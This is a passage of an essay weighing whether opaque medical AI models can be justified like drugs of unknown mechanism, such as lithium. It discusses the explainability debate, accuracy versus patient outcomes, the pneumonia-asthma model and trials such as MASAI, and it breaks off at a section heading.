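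Berman Chan, in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, raises the best-known objection to the comparison with lithium. Psychiatrists who prescribe lithium know, and can look up, which considerations weighed heavily in the decision. These include the patient's unstable moods, the presence of people of the same age and sex in the trials, and the proportion of them who improved. When a black-box model recommends a treatment, the doctor may see an estimated probability of success but not which facts about the patient produced it. Chan argues that even a list of the ages and ethnic groups in the data would not help much, because nobody could tell whether the model gave those characteristics any weight. Knowing the weighted factors would only partly explain the decision.

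Blackman and Veerapen reply that a clinician can compare a patient with the data used to train the model, much as a psychiatrist compares a patient with the people in a trial. The people on whom researchers tested the finished model would be a closer match to a trial's participants, since a model can learn from a group and still perform badly on it. With that change, the reply is good. If the test included hardly anyone over eighty, the doctor of an eighty-five-year-old has the same reason for caution as with a drug whose trial had the same gap. The doctor needs a published description of the test to know this, but doesn't need an explanation of the model's output.

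However, the reply covers only part of what Chan says psychiatrists know. They know whether the evidence applies to the patient, and they also know why they are proposing lithium. How much of this second kind of knowledge a doctor loses depends on the model's job. In the earlier example, a classifier flags 108 women, 9 of whom have cancer. A radiologist can tell a flagged woman that about one in twelve women with this result has cancer, and that a biopsy will show whether she does. That is a good reason for a biopsy, though it includes nothing specific to her breast. Doctors give this kind of reason whenever they act on a screening test.

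A model that recommends treatments is a harder case. Bjerring and Busch imagine a patient called Mary, whose doctor uses a network that outperforms every human expert on a poorly understood type of breast cancer. The network uses hundreds of variables to calculate a 92% chance that she will develop it, and she asks why her risk is so high. In a second version, the network ranks surgical removal of both breasts well above the hormonal treatment she would prefer, and the doctor cannot tell her why the hormonal treatment scored so low.

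Doctors often cannot answer her question about risk anyway. Blackman and Veerapen point to idiopathic illnesses, which have no known cause, and to diagnoses by exclusion, which doctors reach by ruling out the alternatives. They cite an estimate that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom, yet they found nothing in the literature they reviewed suggesting such patients cannot give informed consent.

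Mary's question about treatment is different, because doctors can ordinarily answer it by citing trials that compared the two options. If such trials exist, her doctor can read them and the decision no longer rests on the network. Chan approves of this use of AI as a "co-pilot" and compares it to a spellchecker, which flags a mistake that the writer can then see without help. But Chan points out that such models are attractive mainly because they can find treatments no doctor could have found, by combining scraps of evidence from many sources. The published trials of such a treatment would concern some other illness, so the doctor could not use them to confirm the recommendation and would have to take it on trust. Apart from co-pilot use, Chan would allow opaque models only for patients in dire straits, with their informed consent and under rules like those for experimental therapies.

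In that situation the model has taken the place of the trial. Psychiatrists cannot explain how lithium works, but they prescribe it because of trials in people with bipolar disorder. Mary's doctor has an opaque calculation in favour of a treatment that nobody has tested for her condition. The comparison with lithium would hold only if a trial had also found that patients did better when their doctors followed the network's recommendations. That evidence would be about the practice of following the network, not about any one recommendation.

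Blackman and Veerapen would say that an explanation could not help Mary's doctor. A clinician who has other knowledge about the choice can explain the reasoning to the patient without the model's help, and one who has none could not judge the model's explanation. This argument leaves out doctors who know too little to make the recommendation themselves but enough to spot a bad reason for it, and most doctors are probably in that position some of the time.

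### Pills, radiography machines and guidelines

Pills may be the wrong comparison for AI. Cinà and colleagues note that only specialists may operate a radiography machine, whereas patients take drugs at home. They argue that medicine demands some knowledge of a complex tool's inner workings because the tool can fail in ways its users have to control, and that AI is such a tool. They add that doctors' current acceptance of unexplained treatments doesn't show that the practice is desirable. They think medicine should choose a transparent tool when one is available with a tolerable loss of accuracy.

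Most of what a radiographer has to know, however, is how to operate the machine, including where to position the patient, how much radiation to use, and how to recognise a blurred image and what causes it. The makers of an opaque classifier can supply similar knowledge, such as which scanners it works with, how sharp the image has to be, which groups of patients were missing from the tests and how often it errs in each direction. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *Relative explainability and double standards in medical decision-making*, describe a proposal to add such skills to doctors' training, including how to judge an output's likely accuracy from the quality of the image. They also point out that the knowledge can be divided between people, as when an operator understands a magnetic resonance scanner and a radiologist diagnoses from its images, each without the other's expertise.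 Hospitals do not yet have staff who fill the equivalent roles for AI.

But operating knowledge is more useful when someone understands the causes behind it. Physicists know why metal distorts a magnetic resonance image, so they can expect trouble from a new implant before anyone has scanned it. Psychiatrists can likewise foresee lithium poisoning in a dehydrated patient. The makers of a classifier know some causes too, for example that a network trained on one make of scanner may do badly on another. Mostly, though, they learn how it fails by observing its failures, so they can warn users only about problems that somebody has already found or thought to look for. In this respect, an opaque model is less well understood than lithium.

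Blackman and Veerapen reject the comparison with scanners, since radiologists do understand the physics. They prefer to compare opaque models with clinical practice guidelines, the official advice on how to treat a condition. About half of the recommendations in guidelines rest on expert opinion alone, and doctors weigh them against everything else they know about the patient. The comparison describes well how a doctor should treat an opaque output. It does less to show that the opacity is harmless, because doctors can check the reasoning behind a guideline. A cardiologist who doubts a recommendation can see whether the evidence is weak and read the committee's argument, or find out that there wasn't one. Users of an opaque model may have strong evidence that it is accurate but no argument for a particular output.

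### The charge of a double standard

Even if models differ from drugs, London can still compare them with doctors, whose judgement patients accept although it is opaque too. Shortly before London's essay, *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) made a similar point about decisions in general, including bail, loans and medicine. A UK House of Lords committee had concluded that year that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on a person's life unless it could generate a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues answered that people do not meet this standard either. The reasons people give for a decision are not a record of the mental processes that led to it, and people often invent them afterwards without noticing. A lender may be swayed in the first few seconds by an applicant's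 clothes. A review of research on prejudicial publicity found that it affects judges about as much as jurors, even when they do their best to be impartial.

Psychologists have tried to explain why the two cases feel so different. Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues think people ask for transparency from algorithms because they wrongly believe they already understand how other people decide (described in Young, 2022).

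In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill breaks the argument into two premises and rejects it. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to want AI to be more transparent. The second premise is easier to doubt, because even if doctors and models were equally opaque, a patient could consistently want both to be more open.

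Zerilli and colleagues support some right to an explanation, but they object to demands to see a system's inner workings. They want the sort of explanations people give one another, which rely on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the *intentional stance*, accounting for behaviour by beliefs, desires and reasons. In one of their examples, a driver who missed the cheapest insurance rate learns which factors counted for and against them, and that doing no more than 10% of their driving at night would have been enough to qualify. Their argument therefore gives little support to using a classifier that outputs only the word "suspicious".

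Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, give two arguments for holding algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than people. The first uses the 2018 crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent a wrong reading of the aircraft's angle, and an automatic system pushed the nose down. One could say that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply and "decided" to correct it, but that explanation would not help anyone prevent another crash. Engineers had to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor. The second argument is that people can inspect and change the design of an algorithm far more easily than the wiring of a brain, and that this control makes them more responsible for what the algorithm does. Günther and Kasirzadeh therefore make the higher standard a default that other considerations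 could override, for example if it meant losing a powerful but opaque model that could lead to a breakthrough.

The second argument is that for some networks there are no reasons for anyone to report. An image classifier's output may depend on a quantity such as *x*₁⁷*x*₄∛*x*₅ / *x*₂³, where each *x* is the colour of one pixel. No everyday belief corresponds to this quantity. A post hoc explanation would only approximate it, and nobody could check how faithfully. Günther and Kasirzadeh call such a network a proper black box, and conclude that we can explain only its design.

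This conclusion is less useful in medicine than the aircraft example suggests. The aircraft's fault was in something its engineers had designed, but nobody designed a classifier's weights. A radiologist given a complete account of the classifier's design, including the number of layers, the training procedure and the images used, would not learn why it flagged a particular mammogram as suspicious, though they might well learn that all the images came from a single hospital. The argument gives good grounds for making companies disclose how they built and tested a model, as Blackman and Veerapen also ask, but much weaker grounds for requiring an explanation of each output.

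Kempt and colleagues take a position between the two camps. They argue that AI should be compared with what doctors actually do, not with an ideal diagnosis reasoned out from causes. Doctors use rules of thumb and educated guesses when time is short, and the profession accepts this because the results are reliable enough. By that standard, demands on AI are often too high. But a doctor chooses a rule of thumb, can say which one it was, and can drop it in favour of more tests. An AI tool often supplies the data on which the diagnosis will rest, so the doctor cannot plausibly opt out but still has to answer for the result. Kempt and colleagues think this justifies a higher standard for AI, which they would apply mainly when a regulator certifies the system. The point about opting out is strong if only the program looks at the scan, but much weaker if a radiologist has read it first.

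Critics of the analogy with clinicians also rely on the fact that people can question clinicians, train them and hold them liable. Questioning is the most important of these, and it is still useful even though people have been found to rationalise their decisions. Suppose a radiologist recalls a woman after a mammogram and, when a colleague asks why, points to a cluster of calcium specks near the edge of the image. Perhaps the specks had nothing to do with the decision and the radiologist just had a bad feeling. The colleague can still look at the image, and if there are no specks, something has gone wrong. Colleagues can check a stated reason against the patient, so it is useful even if it misdescribes the radiologist's thinking.

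Clinicians have a less clear advantage in training. A registrar who misses a fracture can hear about it the same afternoon and understand what to look for next time. Engineers can retrain a model and improve it for every hospital that uses it, but they have to test it again to check whether it has become worse at something else.

On liability, Zerilli and colleagues reply that fines and dismissal exist because people have motives that lead them astray. Machines have no such motives, they argue, so punishment only brings people up to a standard that machines already meet. They may be right about incentives, but liability also gives an injured patient compensation and an account of what happened. A court can still order a hospital, doctor or manufacturer to pay, but the account is harder to get when the model is opaque. Blackman and Veerapen quote critics who fear that doctors will be sued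 whether they follow an opaque output or reject it, with no way to defend either choice. They answer that a court should ask whether the doctor's decision was reasonable given everything available at the time, since good decisions sometimes end badly.

### A pill and a program with the same trial result

Holm (2023) distinguishes two views about when doctors may use an opaque output. On the Validation View, they may use it if the system has passed established tests of safety and reliability. On the Explanation View, which Holm defends, they also need access to an explanation of why the system produced that output. The differences between an opaque model and a drug of unknown mechanism are easier to judge when the evidence for both is equal, so suppose researchers run two trials in hospital patients with infections. In one, 1,000 patients take a new pill and 1,000 have the usual care. In the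 other, a program reads the records of 1,000 patients and picks out those who are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so that doctors can treat them at once. Another 1,000 have the usual care. In both trials, 100 patients die under the usual care and 80 with the new method. Nobody knows how the pill works or how the program picks patients.

A doctor is about to give the pill to a frail 84-year-old woman with failing kidneys, but it seems wrong for her. The doctor can read on the label that the kidneys remove the drug, and look up whether anyone like her was in the trial. The doctor can also lower the dose, or measure the level in her blood and stop the drug if it climbs. The doctor still doesn't know whether she would be the one patient in fifty whom the pill saves, but has a specific concern, that the drug will build up, and knows enough about causes to act on it.

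The same doctor then sees a man who is confused and breathing fast. The program has cleared him, but the doctor thinks he has sepsis. The doctor can check the record for a mistyped blood pressure or a missing laboratory result, correct it, and run the program again. The doctor can also order blood tests, fetch a colleague, and look at the patient again in an hour. But the doctor cannot ask whether the program took the patient's confusion into account. If confusion is recorded, the doctor could perhaps change that entry and see whether the output changes. If a colleague had cleared the patient, the doctor would have asked about the confusion, and the colleague might have replied that the patient wasn't confused that morning.

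So far the doctor can decide what to do in both cases. Clinicians already deal with conflicting tests, and Cinà and colleagues give the example of a scan that suggests an infected mass in a patient whose blood shows no sign of infection. They think an explanation would help the doctor decide how far to trust the AI in such a conflict, but the doctor can also weigh an unexplained output by its known error rate.

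If the conflict remains, the critics give different advice. Bjerring and Busch say that if a system is more reliable than any expert, a doctor has a duty, other things being equal, to follow it, although this clashes with the duty to give patients reasons. Chan would have the doctor consult a colleague and, if still unconvinced, either act on their own judgement or tell the patient about the disagreement and let the patient choose.

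The trial compared the program with usual care, so it doesn't show whether doctors should always follow the program or override it when they feel certain. Suppose the doctor and the program disagree about 100 patients, and the program is right about 60 of them. Always following it gives 60 correct decisions. Suppose also that the doctor feels certain in 20 of the 100 cases. If the doctor is right in 14 of those, overriding the program only when certain gives 68 correct decisions, 14 from the doctor and 54 from the program. If the doctor is right in only 8 of them, the same policy gives 56. The trial's result is compatible with both possibilities. Researchers could find out which is true by recording every disagreement and what happened to the patient, without explaining the program.

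With the pill, too, nobody has tested whether this doctor's exceptions help patients, but knowledge of the kidneys gives some reason to expect that they do. With the program, the doctor's exceptions depend on examining the man and ordering more tests. Neither would help a doctor in Mary's case, because her cancer has not begun and no test can confirm a prediction about it.

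## From an accurate output to a patient who does better

According to premise 4, researchers can test an opaque model to a standard comparable with the one for drugs. But a trial of lithium measures how many patients stay well, while a test of an image classifier usually measures how many outputs are correct. A correct output helps a patient only if a doctor notices it, believes it and acts on it, and the treatment that follows does more good than harm. A model can therefore be very accurate without producing any *clinical benefit*, which means an improvement in what happens to patients.

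### A more accurate model that helps less

Suppose a hospital uses a model to look for a dangerous infection in 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have it. Model A has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, so it correctly flags 90 infected patients and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 uninfected ones. Model B has a sensitivity of 80% and the same specificity, so it flags 80 infected patients and 90 uninfected ones. The doctors don't trust A much and act on only half of its alerts, but they act on 80% of B's. Treating an infected patient prevents a serious harm 20% of the time, and treating an uninfected patient causes one 5% of the time.

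| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs per 1,000 patients | 900 | 890 |
| Alerts for ill patients | 90 | 80 |
| Alerts for healthy patients | 90 | 90 |
| Share of alerts doctors act on | 50% | 80% |
| Ill patients who get treatment | 45 | 64 |
| Healthy patients who get treatment | 45 | 72 |
| Harms averted | 45 × 0.20 = 9 | 64 × 0.20 = 12.8 |
| Harms caused | 45 × 0.05 = 2.25 | 72 × 0.05 = 3.6 |
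| Net harms averted | 6.75 | 9.2 |

Model A is more accurate, but patients do better with model B. If a model flags *T* ill patients and *F* healthy ones, and doctors act on a share *u* of the alerts, the net number of harms averted is

*N* = *u*(0.2*T* − 0.05*F*)

An accuracy test measures only *T* and *F*. The part in brackets comes to 13.5 for A and 11.5 for B, so A would do more good if doctors acted on the same share of each model's alerts. For A to match B's 9.2, they would have to act on about 68% of its alerts.

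The example assumes that doctors ignore right and wrong alerts equally often. If they can tell some of them apart, A may do more good than B. Suppose they still act on half of A's alerts, but choose 60 of the 90 right ones and 30 of the 90 wrong ones. A then averts 12 harms and causes 1.5, a net of 10.5, which is more than B's. The result also depends on how well the treatment works. Under the original assumption, if it helped only 5% of ill patients, A would do no net good, and B would do slight net harm because its doctors treat more healthy patients than ill ones.

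Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, give reasons why doctors might treat a model as they treat model A. People often keep rejecting a program's advice after seeing it make even minor mistakes, although following it would serve them better overall. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, and it is most common among experts in the field concerned and people who find the program opaque. Doctors may also want something other than the highest accuracy. In one set of interviews, some pathologists wanted a program only to point out suspicious regions of a slide for them to judge themselves, and one said it didn't have to be very accurate. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that a less accurate model that doctors understand will sometimes do patients more good. They apply London's phrase to the opposite view, arguing that a blanket preference for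 accuracy may also be a lethal prejudice.

The arithmetic supports their point, but 50% and 80% are invented figures, and they cite no trial in which patients did better with a readable model than with a more accurate opaque one. The argument also doesn't refute London, whose conditions already include a prospective trial of outcomes. Such a trial would rank model B above model A. The objection does apply to people who quote London's conclusion but consider only accuracy.

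Doctors may randomly assign patients to two kinds of care only if they are genuinely uncertain which is better. The philosopher Thomas Grote, whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, argues that a model's superior accuracy doesn't remove this uncertainty or make a trial unethical, because nobody can infer better outcomes from better diagnosis.

An American trial from 2021 bears this out with a program that made almost no mistakes. Francis Perry Wilson and colleagues at Yale tested a pop-up alert for acute kidney injury, which doctors define by a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The program checked laboratory results against that definition. The researchers randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six hospitals to have their doctors see the alert or not. Within two weeks, 21.3% of the alert group had got worse, needed dialysis or died, against 20.9% of the others. At the two non-teaching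 hospitals, 15.6% of the alert group died, against 8.6% of the others. The researchers could not explain this difference, which may be partly luck because it appeared at only two of the six hospitals. The program was an accurate, simple rule that anyone could read, so neither opacity nor error can account for the result.

### The pneumonia model and the patients with asthma

A model can also be accurate about a different question from the one a doctor needs to answer. In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that adds up a weight for each risk factor. (AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a model gives a patient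 who died a higher risk than one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5.) The researchers still chose logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, explains why.

Another method in the project learned readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. At home, they would have been in much greater danger. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have turned away some of the people who most needed to be there.

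Nobody could see what the neural networks had learned, but the researchers reasoned that if the rule-based method had found the pattern, the networks certainly had too. They knew how to correct this one error, for example by retraining the networks without the asthma patients. They worried about similar errors they had not found. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive care, and the networks had learned that pregnancy lowers risk. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but a person could find its weight for asthma and change it.

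In 2015 Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed records of 14,199 patients from the project with a newer kind of readable model, which draws a separate curve for each risk factor and adds the results together, along with a few terms for pairs of factors. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two opaque methods. The new model also rated asthma as protective. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which nobody on the original project had noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

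London replies that the model made no mistake. It predicted who would die under the care that hospitals were giving, and patients with asthma did die less often under that care. People call it biased only because they assume it was meant to measure how dangerous the illness would be without treatment, which the records could not show for any patient. Hospitals could have used the same model to find groups of patients who were doing badly under standard care and might need more of it. London thinks the case supports limiting models to the decisions they have been tested on, but gives no reason to insist on models that people can read.

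The two sides largely agree on the facts. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the original model "correct for actuarial use". It would serve a health insurer well but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The two sides disagree about how a hospital would discover the problem. Testing on new records would not have revealed it, because the patients with asthma in those records had also gone to intensive care, so a model that rated asthma as protective would have scored better. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a conference talk, Caruana says the team chose not to use the neural network even though it was accurate on test data.

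London's own test, a prospective trial of the decision to send patients home, would have put patients with asthma at risk and might still have missed the error. Suppose that among 1,000 patients whose doctors follow the model, four more of the 50 with asthma die, while ten of the others avoid a fatal infection that they would have caught in hospital. The trial would show six fewer deaths overall, and nobody would notice the four extra deaths unless they counted the patients with asthma separately. Reading the model exposed this fault without putting patients at risk, but the people who read it recognised the fault only because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

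### Hinton's surgeon

In February 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, described on Twitter a cancer patient's choice between two surgeons. One is an AI that cannot explain how it works but cures 90% of its patients, and the other is a human who cures 80%. Hinton asked whether the patient would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. Most people would presumably say no, and people often take that answer to show that medical AI in general need not explain itself.

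Hinton's example depends almost entirely on the cure rate, an outcome he stipulates. A classifier that finds 90% of tumours may not lead to more cures, since some of those tumours may be incurable, others may be harmless, and the patient's doctor may disregard the output. It would be comparable to a surgeon who cures 90% of patients only if its use had raised the number of patients cured, and few classifiers have been shown to do this.

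Even a cure rate can mislead if one surgeon's patients are sicker than the other's. Suppose an AI surgeon and a human surgeon each cure 95% of early cancers and 70% of late ones. If 80% of the AI surgeon's patients had early cancers, it would cure 90% of its patients overall (76% + 14%). If only 40% of the human surgeon's patients had early cancers, that surgeon would cure 80% overall (38% + 42%). A patient who chose the AI surgeon because of its higher cure rate would be no more likely to be cured, since the two are equally skilled. This problem is why a drug company cannot just report how many of its customers recovered. Randomly assigning patients to treatments removes it.

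With a fair comparison, the example supports the modest conclusion that it would be wrong to ban the better surgeon merely for being opaque. It does not show whether a hospital should prefer that opaque surgeon to a third who cures 89% and can explain every cut. According to the University of Toronto, Hinton has also compared neural networks with people, who recognise a handwritten numeral without being able to say how. That answers a demand for explanations, but it does not show that accurate recognition benefits patients.

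### When accuracy is enough

Doctors do not run a trial of patient outcomes for every new blood test, and it would be unreasonable to require one for every new AI. Sarah Lord, Les Irwig and John Simes proposed in 2006 that showing a new test is as accurate as an old one is enough if it picks out the same kind of patients and trials have already shown that treatment helps them. If the new test also picks out people whom the old one missed, they may have milder or different disease. The existing treatment trials did not include them, so researchers need to find out whether treating them helps.

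The 2018 trial of a program for detecting diabetic retinopathy meets the criterion fairly well. High blood sugar can damage the small vessels at the back of the eye and eventually cause blindness. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues recruited 900 people with diabetes, none of whom had a diagnosis of eye disease, at ten American primary care sites. Clinic staff without specialist training photographed their eyes, and the program reported whether they had more than mild retinopathy, with no doctor reading the images. The researchers compared its results with those of an expert reading centre that had more detailed images. Among the 819 participants with complete results, the program's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, above the minimums of 85% and 82.5% set in advance. The FDA authorised the program in April 2018.

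The study was not randomised, and nobody measured the participants' sight. But trials in the 1970s had already shown that laser treatment roughly halves severe loss of vision in advanced retinopathy, so there is a proven treatment for the disease the test detects. The study could not show whether patients would follow up the result. Risa Wolf and colleagues examined this in 2024 in 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes, randomly assigning 81 to have the AI examination at their diabetes clinic and 83 to the usual referral to an eye specialist. All 81 had their eyes examined within six months, compared with 18 of the 83 who were referred. Of the 25 whose AI result was abnormal, 16 then saw a specialist. That is a large improvement in care, but the other nine did not see a specialist, and a more accurate program would not have changed that.

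### Extra cancers in Swedish screening

Breast screening is harder, because AI finds cancers that radiologists working without it would miss. In Sweden two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial, the largest randomised trial of AI in screening so far, assigned 105,934 women to this standard method or to one in which a program scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the mammograms with lower scores and two read those with the highest. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

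Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers found after a clear screen and before the next is due, or within two years of a woman's last screen. Women tend to find these cancers themselves, and the cancers are typically more aggressive than those found at screening. The counts of readings and of cancers found at screening come from an earlier report on the trial.

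| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The trial tested whether the rate of interval cancers with AI was no more than 20% higher than the standard rate. It was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI passed, since the top of that range is just below 1.20. The range also includes 1, so the result is compatible with no difference. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has the subtitle "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the count, but the difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. Gommers, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2026),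 says that the study was "not powered to show superiority". The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), though the researchers present these as descriptive comparisons, not statistical tests.

The rise in sensitivity may overstate the benefit to patients, because the formula counts every cancer found at screening as a success, whether or not it would have caused harm. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which come to light between screens. With AI it is 338 / (338 + 82). Radiologists using the program found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 had been about to cause symptoms, the interval cancers would have fallen much further. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening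 round, and finding them early may spare women harsher treatment. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, and for those women, surgery is a harm with no benefit. Lund University describes most of the extra cancers as small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, which is encouraging but does not show how many would have become dangerous. To learn that, researchers would need to follow the women for much longer and count deaths from breast cancer.

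The trial gives stronger evidence about workload. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and the women they screened had no more false alarms and, within the trial's margin, no more interval cancers. Breast radiologists are scarce, so this reduction matters in itself. The trial also comes close to providing the evidence that London's conditions call for. It supports using the program with at least one radiologist reading every image, but it would not justify letting the program clear women alone.

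### Other trials of specialised systems

The closest equivalent to a lithium trial for an opaque model was run in Taiwan. Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues (2024) tested a neural network that uses an electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a hospital patient's risk of dying soon. In the randomised trial of nearly 16,000 patients, doctors in one group received an alert when the estimated risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in that group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other. Most of the difference was among patients the network rated high-risk, of whom 16% died with alerts and 23% without. Doctors who received alerts gave these patients more intensive care.

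Nobody can say what the network detected in those tracings, but given the trial, few doctors would wait for an explanation before using it. The overall result was only just statistically significant, so a second trial would be very welcome, as it would be for a drug. The trial also has to make up for our not knowing either what the network detects or which of the doctors' responses kept people alive.

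Trials of AI in colonoscopy have been less consistent. The program watches the video from inside the bowel and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth that may turn into cancer. Many trials have found that doctors detect more polyps with its help. Carolina Mangas-Sanjuan and colleagues (2023) tested whether doctors also find more of the dangerous ones by randomly assigning 3,213 people in Spain, all with blood in a stool test, to a colonoscopy with or without the program. Doctors found cancer or an advanced growth in 34.8% of the people examined with AI and in 34.6% of the others. With AI, they found more polyps of five millimetres or less, which seldom become cancer. Removing these takes time and carries a small risk of bleeding, and some patients then have to come back for check-ups sooner. The program's boxes marked real polyps, but in this trial they did not help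 doctors find more cancers or advanced growths. The program may help more with lower-risk patients or less skilled doctors, but another trial would be needed to show that.

Some trials measure something between accuracy and patient outcomes. In an American trial reported by the health-policy news organisation Tradeoffs, a cardiologist checked 3,495 heart ultrasounds after either a program or a trained technician had made the first measurement of how well the heart pumped. The cardiologist changed more than twice as many of the technicians' readings as the program's by enough to affect treatment, such as whether to implant a defibrillator. Checking the program's readings also took nearly 20% less time. This is good evidence that the program is accurate in a working clinic, judged by the cardiologist's opinion. The trial did not follow the patients to see whether better measurements led to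 longer or healthier lives.

### How often trials measure what happens to patients

Trials like the Taiwanese one are rare. Ryan Han and colleagues reviewed 86 randomised trials of AI in clinical practice in 2024. The main result was positive in 81% of them, but it most often measured how much doctors detected or how well the system performed. Nearly two-thirds of the trials took place at a single centre. The share of positive results is suspiciously high, given that about half of the drugs that reach the last phase of testing fail. Part of the explanation is probably that detection and performance are easier to improve than patients' health. Unpublished failures may explain some of the rest.

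Systems already on sale have even less evidence that they help patients. In 2025, John Lin and colleagues reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 691 AI devices and found that fewer than 1% reported any patient outcomes. In October 2025, a report from a summit of more than sixty experts, convened by the medical journal *JAMA*, came to a similar view. Handler (2025) writes in *AI's Rapid Rise in Medicine Sparks a Call for Guardrails* that few of the tools have been tested for whether they make people healthier, and that hospitals often do not measure the effects of those they use. So premise 4 is weaker as a description of medical AI than as a statement of what is possible. Researchers can test an opaque model for clinical benefit, as the Taiwanese trial did, but they have not done so for most of the models that doctors use now.

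### Whether drug-style trials suit AI

People who disagree about explanation have called for more randomised trials of AI. A 2021 article in *Science*, discussed in Error Statistics' *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), attacked post hoc explanations of medical AI and called for trials of high-risk systems. Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomised Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, also want more trials. They say most studies are done outside the clinic on old records and measure stand-ins for the outcomes that matter. But they argue that AI trials raise methodological problems that drug trials do not, and that researchers have hardly discussed these problems.

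One of the trials they consider, by Haotian Lin and colleagues (2019), tested a program that diagnoses cataracts in children and had done about as well as specialists in earlier tests. The researchers randomly assigned 350 children at eye clinics in China to the program or to a senior consultant. The program's diagnoses were right in 87.4% of cases, compared with 99.1% for the consultants, and it chose the right treatment in 70.8%, compared with 96.7%. It was three times as fast. The result was a useful warning about the earlier tests, but the trial still measured accuracy, which doesn't require randomisation. The program and a consultant could both have judged every child, which would have been a fairer comparison with fewer children. Randomisation is worthwhile when the groups go on to receive different care and researchers record what happens to them.

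A trial that does this has other difficulties. An alert works only through doctors, who differ in skill and change as they use it, whereas a tablet has the same contents whoever prescribes it. Some doctors learn which alerts to ignore, and some may look less carefully themselves. If the same doctors treat both groups, they may apply what they learn from the program to the comparison group, and the trial will then understate the program's effect. Researchers also can't blind the doctors, as they could with a dummy tablet, because a doctor always knows whether an alert has appeared.

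Surgical trials have long faced the same problems. The result of an operation depends on the surgeon's skill, and surgeons always know when they have operated, yet the trials that ended radical mastectomy were sound enough to change practice. In trials of an AI program, researchers can assign whole hospitals or individual doctors instead of patients, and keep the people who assess the outcomes from knowing which group a patient was in. Blackman and Veerapen replied to Chan that a doctor can judge a black box by how its makers developed and tested it, and this holds for these trials too. But a doctor learns from a trial only how the program did with the doctors and patients who took part, and the results may not carry over to another hospital.

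Software also changes faster than trials can test it, whereas lithium is still the same substance that Schou tested in 1954. Handler points out that a hospital's sepsis program may be updated weekly, so it may have changed by the time a trial of it ends. The MASAI trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026, by which time the maker of its program had released newer versions.

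Repeating a five-year trial for every update would be impractical, and the criterion that Lord and colleagues proposed suggests when it would be unnecessary. Researchers could run the old and new versions on the same stored mammograms. If the new version flags nearly the same women, the trial's result still applies to it. If it flags many women whom the old version cleared, nobody yet knows whether finding their cancers helps them.

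## Whether a result holds in the next hospital

Every trial takes place in particular hospitals over a particular period, and most doctors who want to use its result work somewhere else. Psychiatrists rely on lithium trials from other countries without much worry. Under Premise 4, researchers can test a model to a standard comparable with the one for drugs, so a hospital should be able to rely on a model's trial from elsewhere in the same way.

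A model's results may not carry over because of *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases used to build or test it and the cases it is used on. Patients may be older, or may see a doctor at an earlier stage of the disease. Equipment may differ. The eye cameras in Thailand's national screening programme had resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels, according to *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*. Medical practice may differ too. If doctors in one hospital order a certain blood test for everybody, and doctors in another order it only when they are worried, having a test result is a warning sign only in the second hospital. Any of these things can also change over time within one hospital. The maker may release a new version of the model as well. This isn't distribution shift, because the model changes rather than the cases, but the results from testing the old version may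 no longer apply.

### The same model with fewer ill patients

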